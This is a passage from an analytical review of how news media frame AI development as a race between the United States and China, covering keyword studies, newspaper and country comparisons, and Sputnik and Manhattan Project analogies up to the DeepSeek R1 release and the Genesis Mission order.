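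An increase of more than 160-fold need not contradict CSET's finding of a declining or level share over roughly the same period, because the two sources measured different things. Zwetsloot and his co-authors counted one phrase, "AI arms race", across the whole web, while CSET estimated how often a family of phrases appeared in American news about AI. "AI arms race" could have become the fashionable way to describe a competition that journalists had earlier called a battle or a rivalry, without competition framing as a whole becoming more common.

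The Google figures also aren't measured against the total number of pages about AI, which multiplied in those years. Google's totals are rough estimates that include copies of the same text and pages that mention the phrase to reject it. They would include Zwetsloot and colleagues' own essay, which argues against arms-race thinking.

Their LexisNexis figure is smaller, at almost one article a week, or about fifty a year. CSET's broader search, in a selected part of the same database, found an average of about 120 uses of the competition frame a year from 2012 to 2019. By either measure, the phrase was well established by 2018 but appeared in a small part of press coverage of AI.

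The essay also shows why a small part might matter. It reviews Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, in which he warns against treating AI as an arms race. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that coverage of the book nevertheless concentrated on its forecasts of geopolitical competition. The Economist's headline was "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail." A count would not measure how many people that headline reached or how influential they were.

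### Press releases and company rivalry

In the second study, 509 of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame (30%) came from PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute announcements written by companies and other organisations rather than by journalists. PR Newswire alone supplied 380, more than any other source.

Press releases raised the number of articles that used the competition frame but lowered the share that did, because the three wires supplied about 43% of all the AI articles and used the frame less often than the other sources. The rate for each source can be calculated only approximately from CSET's figures for output and frame use, because CSET rounded each source's share of the corpus to a whole percentage.

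| Source | Share of all AI articles | Uses of the competition frame | Uses per 100 of its own AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR Newswire | 28% | 380 | about 1.1 |
| PRWeb | 10% | 99 | about 0.8 |
| Business Wire | 5% | 30 | about 0.5 |
| Morningstar | 8% | 111 | about 1.1 |
| TheStreet.com | 6% | 109 | about 1.4 |
| Forbes | 6% | 230 | about 3 |
| The New York Times | 3% | 105 | about 3 |

Excluding the three wire services raises the competition frame's share for the whole period from about 1.4% to 1.7%. The frame was about twice as common in The New York Times and in Forbes as it was overall.

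The mix of sources could also distort the trend. If press releases made up a growing part of the corpus, the overall share would fall even if every newspaper used the frame as often as before. CSET did not adjust for changes in what LexisNexis carried. Some outlets that used the frames appear in the data only in 2020, the year of the large jump. CSET says its main conclusions hold with or without these outlets, but a yearly series for a fixed set of newspapers would have been more convincing.

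Some important outlets are missing, including The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post, MIT Technology Review and The Verge. The Journal's absence is awkward because its headline "The New Arms Race in AI" helped prompt the first study. CSET warns that adding or removing sources would change the results and advises caution in interpreting them.

CSET's definition of the competition frame included companies, and the results suggest that they made up a large part of the coverage. Articles with this frame mentioned Google more than any other organisation. AI companies received 36% of all mentions of organisations in those articles and other companies 20%, compared with 17% for US government bodies and about 1% for foreign governments.

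These figures probably understate rivalry between states, because the table covers organisations and an article about "China" and "the United States" may not name a ministry or agency. Competition articles mentioned Donald Trump more than any other person, which suggests that geopolitics was well represented too. An article can also mention Google as part of a story about national competition. The figures therefore cannot show how many of the 1,702 uses concerned the United States and China. CSET recommended that future researchers separate competition between states from competition for talent between companies.

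The flat total could hide a rise in talk about beating China and a matching fall in stories about Google competing with Amazon. Until somebody counts the two separately, the series cannot be used to tell whether talk about beating China increased, which is what most readers would want to know.

### How much the search missed

In its one check of the keywords, CSET's team read 250 articles and found six that used one of the four frames but that the search had missed. Most of the rest used some other frame, advertised a product or mentioned AI only in passing. The six are 2.4% of the sample, and the search had flagged only 2.6% of AI articles, so it may have missed about as many articles as it found.

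CSET does not make clear which set of articles it drew its sample of 250 from. If it sampled the 122,360 articles that the search had not flagged, the search missed an estimated 2,900 articles across the four frames. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 1,350 to 6,300. If CSET sampled all the AI articles instead, the estimate would be about 3,000.

By the central estimate, the search found only about half of the articles that used a frame, even if every article it flagged did use one. The real share of such articles would be closer to 5% than 2.6%. Across the full range of estimates, the search found between about a third and about 70% of them.

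CSET does not break down the six missed articles by frame, so it is unknown how many used the competition frame. It also does not report a similar check of the flagged articles, so there is no estimate of precision alongside the weak recall. Wrongly flagged articles may partly offset the missed ones, but by an unknown amount.

Human coders found competition framing in 6.7% of the corpus that Ghosh and Loustaunau used, nearly five times the share that the keyword search found. Some of this gap must come from the sources, since that corpus included Defense One and Foreign Affairs, which regularly cover international rivalry. But doubling the keyword share to allow for missed articles and excluding the press-release wires would still raise it only to about 3.4%.

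None of this accounts for the difference between the rising count and the flat share. The true share could have risen as steeply as the count only if the search had become several times worse at finding the frame by 2020, which is unlikely with a fixed set of stock phrases. But a modest shift in vocabulary or sources could easily produce the difference between 1.4% and 1.3%, so the data cannot show whether competition framing became slightly more or slightly less common.

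### No series after 2020

No published count appears to continue CSET's series past 2020. The figures therefore end before the American chip controls, the releases of ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, and the "Winning the Race" action plan. Competition framing may well have surged after any of these events, but there is no comparable count from the period just before them to measure a surge against.

Later studies of AI coverage have mostly looked for things other than competition framing. The largest, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), combines millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It organises public discussion into three themes: how developers create AI, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and how people should use the technology. The third theme includes the debate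 over whether to slow down or speed up AI development, which is the closest to race framing. But people can want faster development to cure diseases or make money, without thinking of a rival.

CSET published its search patterns and code, so a researcher with access to the same LexisNexis material could extend the series. Raw counts would be even more misleading now than in 2020, because a larger share of American news texts mentions AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) shows this growth since January 2022 using data from Media Cloud, a database of online news.

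The 20-character rule would need revision as well. In 2020, an article on the subject could be expected to use "AI" or "artificial intelligence" close to "race" or "battle". By 2025, articles often used the names of companies and models instead. The sentence "DeepSeek is America's Sputnik moment" clearly expresses the competition frame, but it would not count under the rule as CSET described it.

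## Comparing newspapers and countries

CSET's counts don't show whether American newspapers wrote more about beating China. Scholars who compare newspapers have come closer to answering that question, though few set out to. Some count articles about all Chinese technology, not just AI. Others measure how hopeful or worried the coverage of AI is, which can differ a lot between two newspapers that mention a race equally often.

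### Two American newspapers on Chinese technology

Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, combined counting with close reading of 2,106 articles, 1,019 from The New York Times and 1,087 from The Wall Street Journal. They searched for "China" or "Chinese" together with terms such as "AI", "5G", "big data" and "blockchain", and removed irrelevant and duplicate results by hand. They assigned each article one of four frames: threat, competition, cooperation or confrontation. Competition was the most common frame in both newspapers, at 39% of articles in the Times and 57% in the Journal.

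They conclude that the Journal leans towards competition and the Times towards threat and confrontation. The table shows which themes account for this difference, with their counts given as a share of each newspaper's articles.

| Frame | New York Times | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in digital technology | 28% | 30% |
| Competition between multinational companies | 11% | 26% |
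| Confrontation over digital technology | 15% | 6% |
| Confrontation over trade | 12% | 11% |
| Threat | 27% | 23% |
| Cooperation | 7% | 3% |

The Journal has far more "competition" articles than the Times, and nearly all of the difference comes from stories about companies competing in the market, as one would expect from a business newspaper. The two papers wrote about competition in technology almost equally often. If confrontation over technology also counts as part of the contest with China, the Times is ahead, by 43% to 36%. So the study gives little reason to think that the Journal writes more about a race between the United States and China.

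None of these rows measures talk of an AI race. The tables do not separate AI from 5G or cloud computing, and much of Xie and Jiang's discussion concerns the telecoms company Huawei. One of their close readings deals with phone software that sent users' messages and contacts to servers in China, and another with undersea cables.

The shares are also hard to compare with CSET's. The codebook had no option for an article without a frame, so a plain report on a Chinese company's new cloud service had to be coded as threat, competition, cooperation or confrontation, whereas CSET left most of its AI articles uncategorized. Xie and Jiang give no figure for agreement between coders, who could easily disagree about whether an article shows competition or confrontation.

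A bigger problem is that the sample seems to end in 2020, although the stated period is January 2016 to December 2023. The yearly tables stop at 2020 and already add up to all 2,106 articles, and the codebook has codes only for 2016 to 2020. The sample therefore can't be relied on as evidence about the chip controls or ChatGPT, which both came later.

In the years it covers, the study shows a steep rise in attention. The two newspapers together published 136 articles on Chinese digital technology in 2016, 262 in 2017, 543 in 2018 and 678 in 2019, then 487 in 2020. The largest jump came in 2018, when the trade war began. This pattern is consistent with a shift from company rivalry to rivalry with China within CSET's flat total, but it doesn't establish one, because coverage of AI was growing as well and Xie and Jiang do not break their frames down by year.

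About 27% of the Times articles and 13% of the Journal articles were negative in tone over the whole period, with no statistically significant change from year to year in either paper. Xie and Jiang write of the "growing prevalence" of techno-nationalism, the idea that a country's technology is a measure of its power and security. Their yearly figures show that the number of articles about Chinese technology rose, but cannot show that a larger share of those articles was nationalist.

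### Washington and Hong Kong

*A ‘New Arms Race’?* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) compared how The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post portrayed the competition between the United States and China for leadership in AI. It analysed 3,055 texts using a combination of manual coding, a dictionary and named entity recognition, software that picks out the names of people, organisations and places. Such software can find texts that mention both countries but cannot determine whether the writer treats them as rivals, since an article about a joint American and Chinese research project would also name both.

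The two newspapers had similar ideas of what AI could do but portrayed its risks and conflicts differently. The Washington Post was more critical of AI, while the South China Morning Post presented it as a driver of economic growth and global influence. "Global influence" comes close to race framing because countries can compete for it, but the rest of the contrast is about the technology. A newspaper can distrust AI and still want its own country to develop it first, or welcome AI without considering any rival, so the contrast doesn't show which newspaper used race framing more. The study appeared in March 2022, so the texts it examined also predate the chip controls and ChatGPT.

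The South China Morning Post cannot stand for Chinese state media, so this is not a comparison between the American and the Chinese view. It is a commercial newspaper in Hong Kong, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba bought in 2016, and it publishes in English, largely for local professionals and foreign readers. People's Daily, by contrast, is the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and its articles show what the party wants officials and the public to hear.

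The South China Morning Post works under political pressure, especially since Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. That pressure may keep the paper from printing some things, but what it does print is not a government statement. There are also more ordinary explanations for its optimism, since many of its readers work in business and its owner develops AI. Ownership can't fully explain the optimism, though, because The Washington Post belongs to Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, which also develops AI, and it was the more critical of the two papers.

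The same difficulty affects *The Many Morals of AI*, in which Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman compare news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The Chinese sample consists of 986 articles from the South China Morning Post, a commercial paper in Hong Kong, and 700 from China Daily, an English-language newspaper that the Chinese state runs for readers abroad. It includes nothing from the Chinese-language press, which most people in China read.

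### Optimism and caution

Piper and Pearman collected articles from 12 newspapers and broadcasters between January 2022 and September 2024, and kept the 8,924 that had AI as one of their three main topics. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each article in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers judged the keywords at least moderately relevant for 96% of the GPT-4o sample and 82% of the Gemini sample.

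North American articles were more likely to yield words like "skepticism", "risk" and "greed", and less likely to yield "progress", "cooperation" and "competitiveness". "Competitiveness" is the closest word in the study to race framing, but its lower frequency is only limited evidence against beating China being the main lesson of American AI stories. The word could also be the moral of a story about a start-up, and a story about losing to China could just as well produce "security". Piper and Pearman count "security" as a sign of caution, along with "privacy" and "fairness", so an article urging America to hurry could be grouped with those urging restraint.

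Much of the caution in North American articles on AI reflected the generally negative tone of North American coverage. Based on the models' labels, about 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13–15% in the other regions, but so were about 41% of North American articles on other subjects. North American AI articles were 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points among articles of similar tone. After this adjustment for tone, the Middle Eastern outlets no longer differed detectably from the North American ones, while the Chinese and Indian outlets were still less cautious.

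The adjustment may go too far, because writers with real worries about AI tend to write articles that are both negative and cautionary. Comparing only articles of similar tone therefore removes some of the concern the researchers wanted to measure. Even so, the result is a useful warning for anyone who finds more conflict in American news about AI, since American journalists may write that way about most things. A study needs to compare AI articles with articles on other topics to rule that out.

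Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three trained students code a much smaller sample of 208 articles for 40 variables. The articles appeared between July 2021 and June 2022, 100 of them in The Wall Street Journal, 60 in The New York Times and 48 in The Washington Post. The coders agreed well, with Krippendorff's alpha generally above 0.80. The study's coding is the best documented among the newspaper comparisons, but none of the main categories covers a race between states.

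The closest category to race framing is harm from crime, war and security problems, which came up in about 10% of the articles. Most of the coding concerned whether an article stressed benefits or drawbacks, and race framing does not fit that scheme. Senator Cruz, for example, both promised victory and warned of defeat in his call to outrace China, so a coder could reasonably have put it on either side. Vicsek and colleagues may also have excluded many race stories by keeping only articles that discussed AI in the title or first paragraph. This would leave out a report on trade with China that did not discuss AI until halfway through.

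The Journal again stood out, with benefits dominating in 58% of its articles, compared with 38% in the Times and 29% in the Post. With so few articles, the difference between the Times and the Post could easily be due to chance, but the Journal's lead over both is too large for that.

The choice of sources made an even bigger difference. Benefits dominated in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of articles that cited nobody with such a stake. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the Times still stressed the drawbacks, compared with 7% in the Journal.

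A newspaper's choice of sources matters for race framing because companies and officials tend to talk about different kinds of competition. In Xie and Jiang's data, companies were the main promoters of the frame in 48% of the Journal's articles and 38% of the Times's, while governments were the main promoters in 28% of the Journal's and 35% of the Times's. That might be why the Journal had more stories about market competition. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, only 35 articles cited a politician or government source, while 155 cited someone from a company. If politicians talk the most about beating China, a year of news that relied largely on company sources is likely to contain little of that talk.

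### Britain, India and other countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa from January 2022 to October 2024. They collected 31,252 English-language articles and used GPT-4o to find and classify the harms attributed to AI in each one. The classifications had an F1 score of 0.90 on a sample of 300 harms that the researchers had labelled themselves. They excluded sites that distribute press releases, which had made up much of CSET's corpus.

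The categories came from a list of AI risks compiled at MIT. The list includes "competitive dynamics", which covers states racing each other to build AI, as one of six entries under socioeconomic and environmental harm. Allaham and colleagues report figures only for that broad heading, which covered 45% of the South African articles, 37% of the American and British ones, 35% of the Australian, 29% of the Indian and 25% of the Israeli. These figures combine any race stories with stories about jobs, inequality and power stations. The study also looked only for harms, so it would not count an editorial that urged India to win the AI race without mentioning any harm.

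Their sample underrepresents newspapers with paywalls. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had located, mostly because the rest had disappeared or required a subscription. The results therefore cover what people can read for free and are hard to compare with studies of the Times and the Journal.

Wang, Downey and Yang, in *AI anxiety?*, studied nine British, Chinese and Indian newspapers from 2011 to 2022. They used topic modelling, in which software groups words that often occur together and the researcher decides what each group is about. They found both utopian and dystopian stories about AI, and concluded that debates in each country largely reflected its own priorities and fears. *Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* reaches a similar conclusion about coverage in the generative AI years. Its coders looked for a fixed list of hopes and fears in British,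 American, Chinese and Indian newspapers, and found that the British and American papers dwelt more on risks such as job losses.

If newspapers project national concerns onto AI, "race" probably means different things in different countries. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, by Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, studies this among companies, governments, academics, media and civil society groups in the United States, China and Germany. The "AI race" took very different forms in the three countries, according to *New Publication Explores Global AI Imaginaries*, a summary from ZeMKI, a media research centre in Bremen. American speakers often talked about competition through innovation, while the state's vision dominated in China. Speakers in the European Union emphasised regulation and digital sovereignty, meaning control over one's own digital infrastructure. A German speaker who says that Europe is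 falling behind may therefore be as worried about dependence on American companies as about China. Because the study covers a range of public voices, it does not show how often newspapers in any of the three countries described AI as a race.

Some European journalists use the word "race" sceptically. In January 2026 the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle put it in quotation marks in the headline *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). One headline doesn't show that European outlets do this regularly, but if they do, researchers who count such headlines as race framing when comparing countries would mistake scepticism for enthusiasm.

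*News media goes over the top*, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), argues instead that the American side dominates global media coverage of the "tech war", and that coverage of President Biden's sanctions on Chinese technology used "war framing". If so, newspapers in third countries may be repeating Washington's language more than expressing national concerns. The commentary gives examples but no counts. A researcher could test the claim by separating articles written by a newspaper's own staff from those taken from American news agencies, but the comparisons described here do not report their results that way.

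These studies also rely heavily on English. The Indian outlets in *The Many Morals of AI* are The Times of India, Hindustan Times and The Hindu, which all publish in English, and Allaham and colleagues deliberately chose English-language articles that they could read themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* notes that most research on stories about AI concerns the English-speaking world. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an exception, a study of The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more nuanced and critical reporting than the usual complaint about AI hype suggests. But it was about hype, and a newspaper can report soberly on what AI does while still describing a global contest to build it.

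### Right-leaning newspapers and geopolitics

In 2018 Brennen and co-authors found that right-leaning British outlets highlighted "issues of economics and geopolitics", including national security, while left-leaning ones wrote more about discrimination and privacy. Allaham and colleagues cite this result alongside a later study by Roe and Perkins, who found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because full articles may differ in ways that their headlines don't show. But the evidence that right-wing newspapers are keener on the AI race is weaker than one might expect.

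American evidence adds little here. Allaham and colleagues sorted 7,893 American articles by the political leaning of the outlet. Misuse of AI came up in 43% of the articles from right-wing outlets, a higher share than in any other group. The paper's examples have little to do with China. They include fears that the government would "make AI woke" and that chatbots favoured left-wing news sources. Misuse also covers cyberattacks and disinformation, so the category may include stories about a foreign rival, but the published figures do not separate them. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-wing outlets, so a few widely reported controversies could have shaped the result.

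### Did race framing rise after 2022?

The amount of AI news rose. Vicsek and colleagues counted the articles on AI in their three newspapers from 2010 to 2024 and found that the number climbed from about 2016 to a peak in 2019, declined, then surged in 2023. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) found about five times as many AI headlines in ten American and European newspapers after the release of ChatGPT as before. Readers could therefore have seen far more AI race rhetoric in 2023 even if its share of AI coverage had fallen.

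The studies of 2022–2024 described here cannot show whether the share rose, because they pool the whole period or measure something else. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes the release of DeepSeek's R1 and the "Winning the Race" action plan. It classifies the headlines' framing by tone and by time, such as whether a headline is about the future. Neither classification would detect a change from stories about products to stories about China.

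CJR, an American magazine about journalism, remarked that much of the coverage in the weeks after R1 presented DeepSeek "through a geopolitical lens", as investors had when they spoke of a Sputnik moment. This is plausible, since the story was about a Chinese company catching up with American ones and would have been hard to report without comparing the two. But it is only the impression of people who follow the press closely.

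### Which differences recur

The best-supported difference is between The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times. One study found the Journal less negative than the Times about Chinese technology in 2016–2020, and another, with different coders, found it more positive about AI in 2021–2022. Vicsek and colleagues report that Yi and co-authors also found left-leaning American outlets more critical of AI. CSET found more advocacy in Defense One than in Reuters, which also suggests that the type of publication matters. Adding a business newspaper to a corpus halfway through is therefore likely to change the results.

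In several studies, American newspapers are also more critical of AI than the Chinese and Indian ones, both before and after ChatGPT. These findings are not fully independent, because the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post appear in both Nguyen and Hekman's comparison and *The Many Morals of AI*. Part of the gap also reflects the generally darker tone of North American news. The studies show a difference in attitudes to the technology, but none shows that American newspapers talk about an AI race more, or less, than newspapers elsewhere.

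Each of the results closest to race framing comes from a single study. Only Xie and Jiang found that the Journal's extra competition stories were mostly about companies and that the Times had more stories of confrontation over technology. The link between right-leaning newspapers and geopolitics comes from one study of the British press in 2018. The finding that versions of the "AI race" differ between countries comes from one study that did not focus specifically on newspapers.

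## Comparisons with Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

To convey how serious an AI race is, speakers often compare it to the launch of Sputnik or to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The speaker picks out features that the present seems to share with the past event, leaves out the others, and implies that the country should respond as it did then. A critic can object that a chosen feature does not fit the present, that an omitted one matters more, or that the old response would not work now.

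The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957, and Americans panicked about how far behind they seemed to be. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Huw Roberts recalls that President Eisenhower warned in 1958 of a threat to American leadership and security if the gap lasted. The United States founded its space agency, NASA, soon afterwards. Speakers who invoke Sputnik usually mean a rival's surprise lead and a public effort to catch up. They tend not to mention how exaggerated the fear was. For a few years after the launch, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, although the United States was ahead.

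The Manhattan Project comparison suggests a secret, state-run programme that ends in a decisive weapon. It also assumes that the basic science is ready. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) examined the idea that AI research resembled nuclear physics in the 1930s, so that a huge engineering effort could bring one well-funded actor to artificial general intelligence (AGI) much sooner than its rivals expected. The paper considered basic research on AGI much less mature than nuclear physics had been just before the Manhattan Project. AI has advanced too far since 2020 for that judgement to be relied on now, but whether the basic science is ready still matters, because money speeds up engineering more reliably than discovery.

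### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik

In an early and much-repeated Sputnik comparison for AI, China was the country taken by surprise. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. China's State Council published its AI plan that July. In August, an article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) suggested that AlphaGo might have been a second Sputnik.

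The evidence that the Go defeats influenced the plan came from two professors who had advised the Chinese government and spoke to The New York Times. Quartz pointed out that the Times did not name the professors. Axios (2017), citing the Times, wrote simply that the Go "debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) later presented the Sputnik moment as established fact.

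Belfer and CFR choose the 2016 defeat of Lee Sedol as China's Sputnik moment, while Kai-Fu Lee chooses the defeat of Ke Jie in *AI Superpowers*. The earlier match is the better candidate, because the State Council's plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat, which is very little time to write a national strategy. Axios also reports that Beijing blocked live coverage of Ke Jie's defeat, while Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, says in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* that the 2016 match "was broadcast all throughout China". He points to search data from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, but such data can show only public interest, not whether officials changed their plans.

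According to CFR, China learned from AlphaGo that AI would be critical to economic and military power, and that China was behind. The comparison with Sputnik leaves out that a private company built AlphaGo to play a board game, whereas a rival government launched Sputnik on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads.

Meng's *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023) is a scholarly study based on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen and Guiyang. Meng argues that in Chinese discussion of AI, the logic of international capital converges with that of a state focused on development. This fits poorly with the Cold War picture of two separate economic blocs. But the study is interpretive, so it cannot show how common the Sputnik comparison was in China.

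### Altman's reported claim

According to The New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats the report and quotes an official who concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. Both accounts rely on The New Yorker, so they do not corroborate each other.

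A claim about a secret programme is hard to refute, because secrecy would explain the lack of visible evidence. Still, the visible evidence gives the claim little support. China published its 2017 plan openly, and Transformer notes that the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led AGI effort would need. The history of the Manhattan Project is also a reason not to take such claims on trust. Fear of a German bomb helped to launch it, but the German programme turned out to be far behind.

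Altman reportedly made the claim in private, so a study of news articles from 2017 would have missed it.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, turned the comparison into a formal proposal. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and it wanted the defence secretary to give AI-related items a "DX rating", the highest priority for defence orders. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, so the vote does not show how strongly each of them supported this one.

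The commissioners kept the urgency of the Manhattan Project and the idea of a single prize, but proposed a different organisation. Under their proposal, the work would go to companies that already compete to sell AI. The Manhattan Project also relied on industrial contractors, but the army ran it and nobody was selling the product to the public.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines how such a programme could succeed or fail, traces the idea to years of discussion in Silicon Valley. It credits a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with bringing it into the mainstream. The essay came out five months before the commission's report, which is consistent with this account. But the account comes from people close to the debate, and nobody seems to have measured how the phrase spread.

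The proposal's prominence also does not show how much effect it had. Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. But *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, found that the proposal had not yet significantly influenced US military or industrial policy. The dominant view was still that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to one decisive system.

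Some critics accept that AI could be decisive and argue that this makes the race dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that an intense arms race could start merely because the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to take over the world. Secrecy might not protect the leader for long. In work reviewed by Sophia Hatz in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies undermined the Manhattan Project's security. He argues that even with protection as strict as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The leader would then have little time for safety work.

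### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, but the wider public reaction peaked a week later. By then, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store and Nvidia had lost roughly $590 billion in market value. The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that the Columbia Journalism Review quotes. His comparison put the United States in the position that the earlier one had assigned to China.

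Commentators questioned the analogy on several grounds. Sputnik was the first artificial satellite, whereas R1 followed a similar OpenAI model. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* acknowledges that R1 beat that model on three benchmarks and was 27 times cheaper to use, but still calls R1 less capable than American models. Roberts notes that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips bought before US export controls covered them, and that Western companies could copy its published techniques. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, adds that the Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American expertise, while DeepSeek drew on American research and supply chains.

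In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria called the DeepSeek episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik", partly because DeepSeek was a private company. Few people in 1957 believed that the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's.

Roberts also takes a real Sputnik moment to mean that China had surpassed American capabilities, and he describes two ways this could happen. China might pull ahead by using AI more widely in its economy, which Americans would realise only slowly. Or Chinese scientists might succeed with another approach, such as brain-inspired AI, while American companies were still betting on larger models, and that would come as a sudden shock.

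People who accept the Sputnik comparison can still favor different policies. The response to Sputnik included a new government agency and public spending on science. R1 caused similar alarm, but David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded by defending deregulation. He said President Trump had been right to rescind Biden's executive order on AI because the order had "hamstrung" American companies.

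Some commentary used precedents other than Sputnik. Sun and Zhang (2025) mention a Chinese commentator who compared R1's release to Pearl Harbor, which presents a technical surprise as an act of war.

### How Chinese outlets answered

Several Chinese state outlets rejected the Sputnik label in their English-language coverage. In the state broadcaster CGTN's video report *Is DeepSeek America's 'Sputnik Moment'?* (2025), Angela Li of the LSE China Development Forum called the comparison overly simplistic because supply chains and technology are so interdependent. She urged the United States to give up zero-sum thinking.

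In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, a China Daily column, Zhou (2025) quoted an answer about the metaphor from DeepSeek's chatbot that included advice to "avoid being swayed by label-based narratives". Zhou presented the answer as a synthesis of online discussion, but a chatbot's reply to one question is not a survey of opinion. Zhou rejected the metaphor but kept much of its language of rivalry, calling China's rise "unstoppable" and attempts to contain it futile.

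People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) proposes replacing the Sputnik label with "DeepSeek Moment", a term for breakthroughs that are cheap, open and useful to poorer countries. It attributes the Sputnik label to a "Cold War mentality" and contrasts this with a Chinese tradition of harmony, yet it sets China against the West about as firmly as the label does. It describes Chinese research as focused on civilian uses, although its opening list of Chinese achievements includes hypersonic systems.

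Other Chinese writers have used the label as a compliment. *Seedance 2.0 showcases both the ‘fertile ground’ and the ‘highlight moments’*, an article on a Shanghai government website, cites the American debate about a "Sputnik moment" as a measure of DeepSeek's impact, then praises newer Chinese products such as the video generator Seedance 2.0. All these articles addressed foreign readers, so the Chinese-language press may have responded differently.

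### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), begins by placing America in a race for "global technology dominance". It instructs the Department of Energy to combine supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform, where AI agents would test hypotheses and automate research in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear fusion.

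The programme has a historical link to the Manhattan Project, because the department and its national laboratories grew partly out of it. The order also requires security checks on the platform's users. But the programme has many scientific goals instead of one weapon, it is open to companies and universities, and officials are to look for opportunities for international collaboration. Trump gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one problem, "subject to available appropriations". Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research funding.

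In a press release issued the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (White House, 2025), the administration said the mission was "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program". McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that officials were comparing its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program. The officials probably wanted to convey only that the mission would be large, fast and successful, as both projects were. The projects have little else in common, since the first was a secret weapons programme and the second put astronauts on the Moon on live television.

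### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to measure how often people compare AI to Sputnik or the Manhattan Project. CSET searched for "Sputnik", but only as one sign of the wider competition frame. Hatz treats the Manhattan Project as part of a nuclear analogy that also covers deterrence, arms control and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. She found that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection probably favoured this conclusion, because she excluded works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case. A short article arguing only that the analogy is misleading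 could have been excluded on both grounds.

Her review also shows that people can use nuclear history to argue for cooperation as well as for racing. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the scholars she covers, studied the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed putting atomic energy under international control. The effort failed, but it gives advocates of cooperation a precedent from the same period as the bomb.

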